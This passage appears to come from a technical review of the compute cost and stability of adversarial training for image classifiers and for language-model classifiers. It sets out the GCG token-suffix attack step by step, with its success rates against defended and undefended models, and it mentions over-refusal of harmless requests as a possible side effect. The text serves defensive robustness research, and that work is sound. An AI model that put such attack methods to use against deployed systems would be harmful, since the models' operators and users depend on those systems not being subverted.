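RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 models on the leaderboard and found none newer than 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model has 75.3% robust accuracy, only 1.6 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the best has 62.1%. On clean images, the 30 ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

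Higher ImageNet results exist outside the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a very large vision transformer. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues cited earlier.) Their method, AdvXL, trains mostly on small images:

1. Train on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels.
2. Continue on 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels.
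3. Finish on 6.4 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels.

A vision transformer cuts each image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. With patches 14 pixels wide, the three image sizes give 36, 256 and 576 patches per image. The first stage accounts for 93% of all the patches processed. Training on every sample at 224 pixels would have required processing almost seven times as many patches in total. AdvXL's attack takes only two or three steps, so each update needs three or four passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10.

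Attacks this short are common at this scale. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated its test images with four ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD and three of them for 300 epochs. With 1.28 million training images and four passes per image per epoch, 300 epochs take 1.5 billion image passes. That is about 28 times as many as in the earlier CIFAR-10 example of PGD-10 training, and each ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

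Adversarial training uses similar attacks on models that combine images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trained CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, ending the training with a four-step attack. It then trained LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input, using three-step attacks at a budget of 4/255 and five-step attacks at 8/255.

If the curvature view is right, few attack steps should be enough at a budget as small as 4/255. These models' success fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence about stability because developers have little reason to publish failed runs. A large dataset does not prevent failure, since the ImageNet experiments described earlier included one-step collapse, severe robust overfitting and the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues observed. Architecture could also change the risk. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for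 ImageNet* found that replacing the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutions noticeably improved robustness, so thresholds measured on small residual networks may not apply to transformers.

### Attacking features instead of pixels

An attack can also start partway through the network. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) freeze a pretrained network and train only a small added module, the adapter. They run an image through the first few layers and perturb the resulting features with PGD, so each attack step runs through only the later layers. They train the adapter to recover features that still lead to the correct class.

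On CIFAR-10, a batch took 1.862 seconds with ordinary PGD training and 0.444 seconds with this method. When the adapter was used but the attack still targeted pixels, a batch took 1.187 seconds. Just over half of the time saved therefore came from moving the attack to a later layer.

The saving requires tuning a new setting, the limit on how far an attacker may move a feature. Unlike a pixel budget, this limit has no natural meaning. Attacking the third layer with the same relative perturbation size as the first gave 37.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 92.9%. With a size chosen for the third layer, accuracy rose to 92.8%.

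Those accuracies were measured against an attacker who knew the backbone but not the adapter. When the attacker could see both, an adapter on an ordinary backbone kept only 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. On a backbone already trained with PGD, the adapter raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.4% to 51.6% but lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.4 points, so it is unclear whether it made the network more robust. Almost all the robustness against a fully informed attacker came from the backbone, whose adversarial training is not included in the 0.444 seconds per batch. Wu and colleagues' 70.8% on ImageNet was also measured with the adapter hidden from the attacker, so it is not comparable with AdvXL's 71.0%.

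Wu and colleagues report no robust overfitting in 50 epochs, about twice as long as the adapter needed to converge. That run probably used their ordinary backbone. If so, the network had very little robustness to lose against a fully informed attacker.

### Why searching over tokens takes so much more computation

An attacker can change a pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but can change text only by replacing one token with another. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but it describes only tiny changes, so its estimates for whole substitutions are often wrong. The attacker therefore has to try many candidates, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token suffixes.

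The standard search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use this version. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who studied self-fitting.)

1. Append ten tokens to the input and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.
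2. For each position, use the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements.
3. Draw 128 substitutions at random from these lists and run the model on each.
4. Keep the one that raises the loss most, and repeat.

One substitution therefore takes the equivalent of 130 forward passes (two for the gradient and 128 for the candidates), compared with two for a gradient step on the embeddings.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) therefore uses PGD to perturb the embeddings directly. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes work from before today's chatbots that did the same for BERT, a smaller language model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs the hidden activations at an intermediate layer. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any real text, so both methods train against a different attacker from the one the model will face.

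The table shows the number of forward passes for one 512-token example on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights. The counts are based on He and colleagues' settings and formulas for CAT and LAT, and a GCG search of 20 substitutions.

| Training method | Attack | Passes for the attack | Passes for the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CAT | 10 steps on embeddings | 20 | 4 | 24 |
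| LAT | 8 steps on activations at layer 4 | 14.75 | 7 | 21.75 |
| Training on GCG examples | 20 substitutions | 2,600 | 3 | 2,603 |

LAT's backward passes stop at layer 4, so each runs through 27 of the 32 layers, which reduces computation only slightly. With eight steps, CAT would take 20 passes, fewer than LAT, partly because CAT updates only a small set of added weights. Nearly all the advantage over GCG comes from replacing a search with gradient steps, whichever layer the attack perturbs.

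Developers can train a model on real token attacks if they reuse each one many times. R2D2, a method that keeps a growing pool of GCG examples, took about 490 forward passes per training example on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 times the computation of LAT. On two smaller models, it took only five to six times as much.

### Reducing the cost of latent training

He and colleagues then reduced the compute that LAT needs in two ways. They studied language-model-based classifiers that sort text into one of two classes, such as spam or not spam. They did not test models that generate text.

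For the defence, they freeze the model and train a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out 64 directions among the thousands in $h$, and the correction replaces the activation along those directions with a learned linear function of $h$. The attack computes its perturbation on a copy of the model without the quarter of feed-forward neurons that least affect the loss.

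Averaged over three models, the method used 29.6% fewer operations per step than LAT and trained 0.0118% of the weights. The reduction in operations was 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, 41% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 31% for Pythia-1.4B. Under the paper's formulas, the Llama figure matches an attack on the full model instead of the reduced copy, so that reduction seems to come entirely from an update that needs less computation. Part of Qwen's larger reduction comes from attacking a later layer than the LAT run did, which shortens every backward pass. Measured time fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, while peak memory fell by more than half on both.

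He and colleagues call the loss of robustness moderate. On film reviews, GCG's success rate rose from 2% with LAT to 15% with the cheaper method on Llama, from 10% to 26% on Qwen, and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. The average rate nearly tripled but stayed far below the 97% or more for undefended models. On spam detection with Pythia, however, the cheaper method was more robust than LAT, with GCG succeeding 8% of the time instead of 29%.

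Results with the reduced copy also suggest that a training attack has to fit the model closely. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the copy's neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. Choosing the quarter at random raised it to 95%. Perturbations from a poorly matched copy gave almost no protection, much as adversarial examples from other networks were a poor substitute in image training.

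### Evidence of instability in language models

The clearest sign of unstable training in this study is that He and colleagues cut the learning rate for R2D2 on Llama-3.1-8B to a quarter of its usual value and halved the batch size "to prevent clean-accuracy collapse." This collapse differs from catastrophic overfitting, which usually raises clean accuracy. Halving the batch size also doubled the search computation per training example, because the same GCG search was spread over half as many examples. This helps explain why R2D2 took so much more computation on Llama than on the other models.

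LAT also failed against token attacks on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens. GCG succeeded 88% of the time against the LAT-trained model and 92% against the undefended one, although the LAT-trained model classified every clean input correctly. R2D2, which trains on token attacks, reduced GCG's success rate to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the suffix is nearly as long as the input. The LAT-trained model resembles a collapsed image classifier in that it is accurate on clean inputs but defenceless against a stronger attack. But it may never have been robust to GCG, and the result doesn't show how its robustness changed during training.

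A smaller anomaly is that random suffixes succeeded more often than GCG (38% against 26% of the time) on the Qwen model trained with the less computationally demanding method. Random search tried 500 suffixes per input, whereas GCG used about 1,300 forward passes, so a lack of computation does not explain GCG's lower success rate. He and colleagues suggest the reason is that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one class. Gradient masking is another possible reason when random search beats a gradient-based attack.

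These experiments leave most questions about instability unanswered, including whether sudden collapse occurs in language models. The main results give one figure per setting, with no spread between seeds, and describe only finished models, so we cannot tell from them whether robustness ever fell suddenly. A lack of reported cases would not show that collapse does not happen. The experiments also used two-class classifiers, so they could not test for the side effects one would worry about in a chatbot, such as refusing harmless requests or losing the ability to write. Clean accuracy on film reviews was one to five points lower with LAT than without a defence, but that is a narrow measure of general ability.

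Judging from image models, sudden collapse seems unlikely with the settings that He and colleagues used. Each attack step covers a tenth of the budget in CAT and a fifth in LAT, compared with a quarter in standard PGD-10 training, which rarely collapses at 8/255. A one-step latent attack would be riskier if the curvature view also holds for language models. Training only a small correction might limit weight drift, but it doesn't rule out collapse, because a single channel was enough to sustain the shortcut in one collapsed image classifier.

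Latent training may also fail in a way that has no close counterpart in pixel attacks, because the pixel range is fixed but a model can change the size of its own activations. If training doubles the activations and later layers rescale them, a perturbation of fixed size has half its former effect. The model then looks more robust to latent attacks without resisting any more token attacks. Wu and colleagues scale their perturbations with the average size of the features, which would prevent this. The LAT runs by He and colleagues use a fixed radius and update all the weights, so they could fail this way. Researchers could check by recording the size of the activations alongside GCG's success rate during training.
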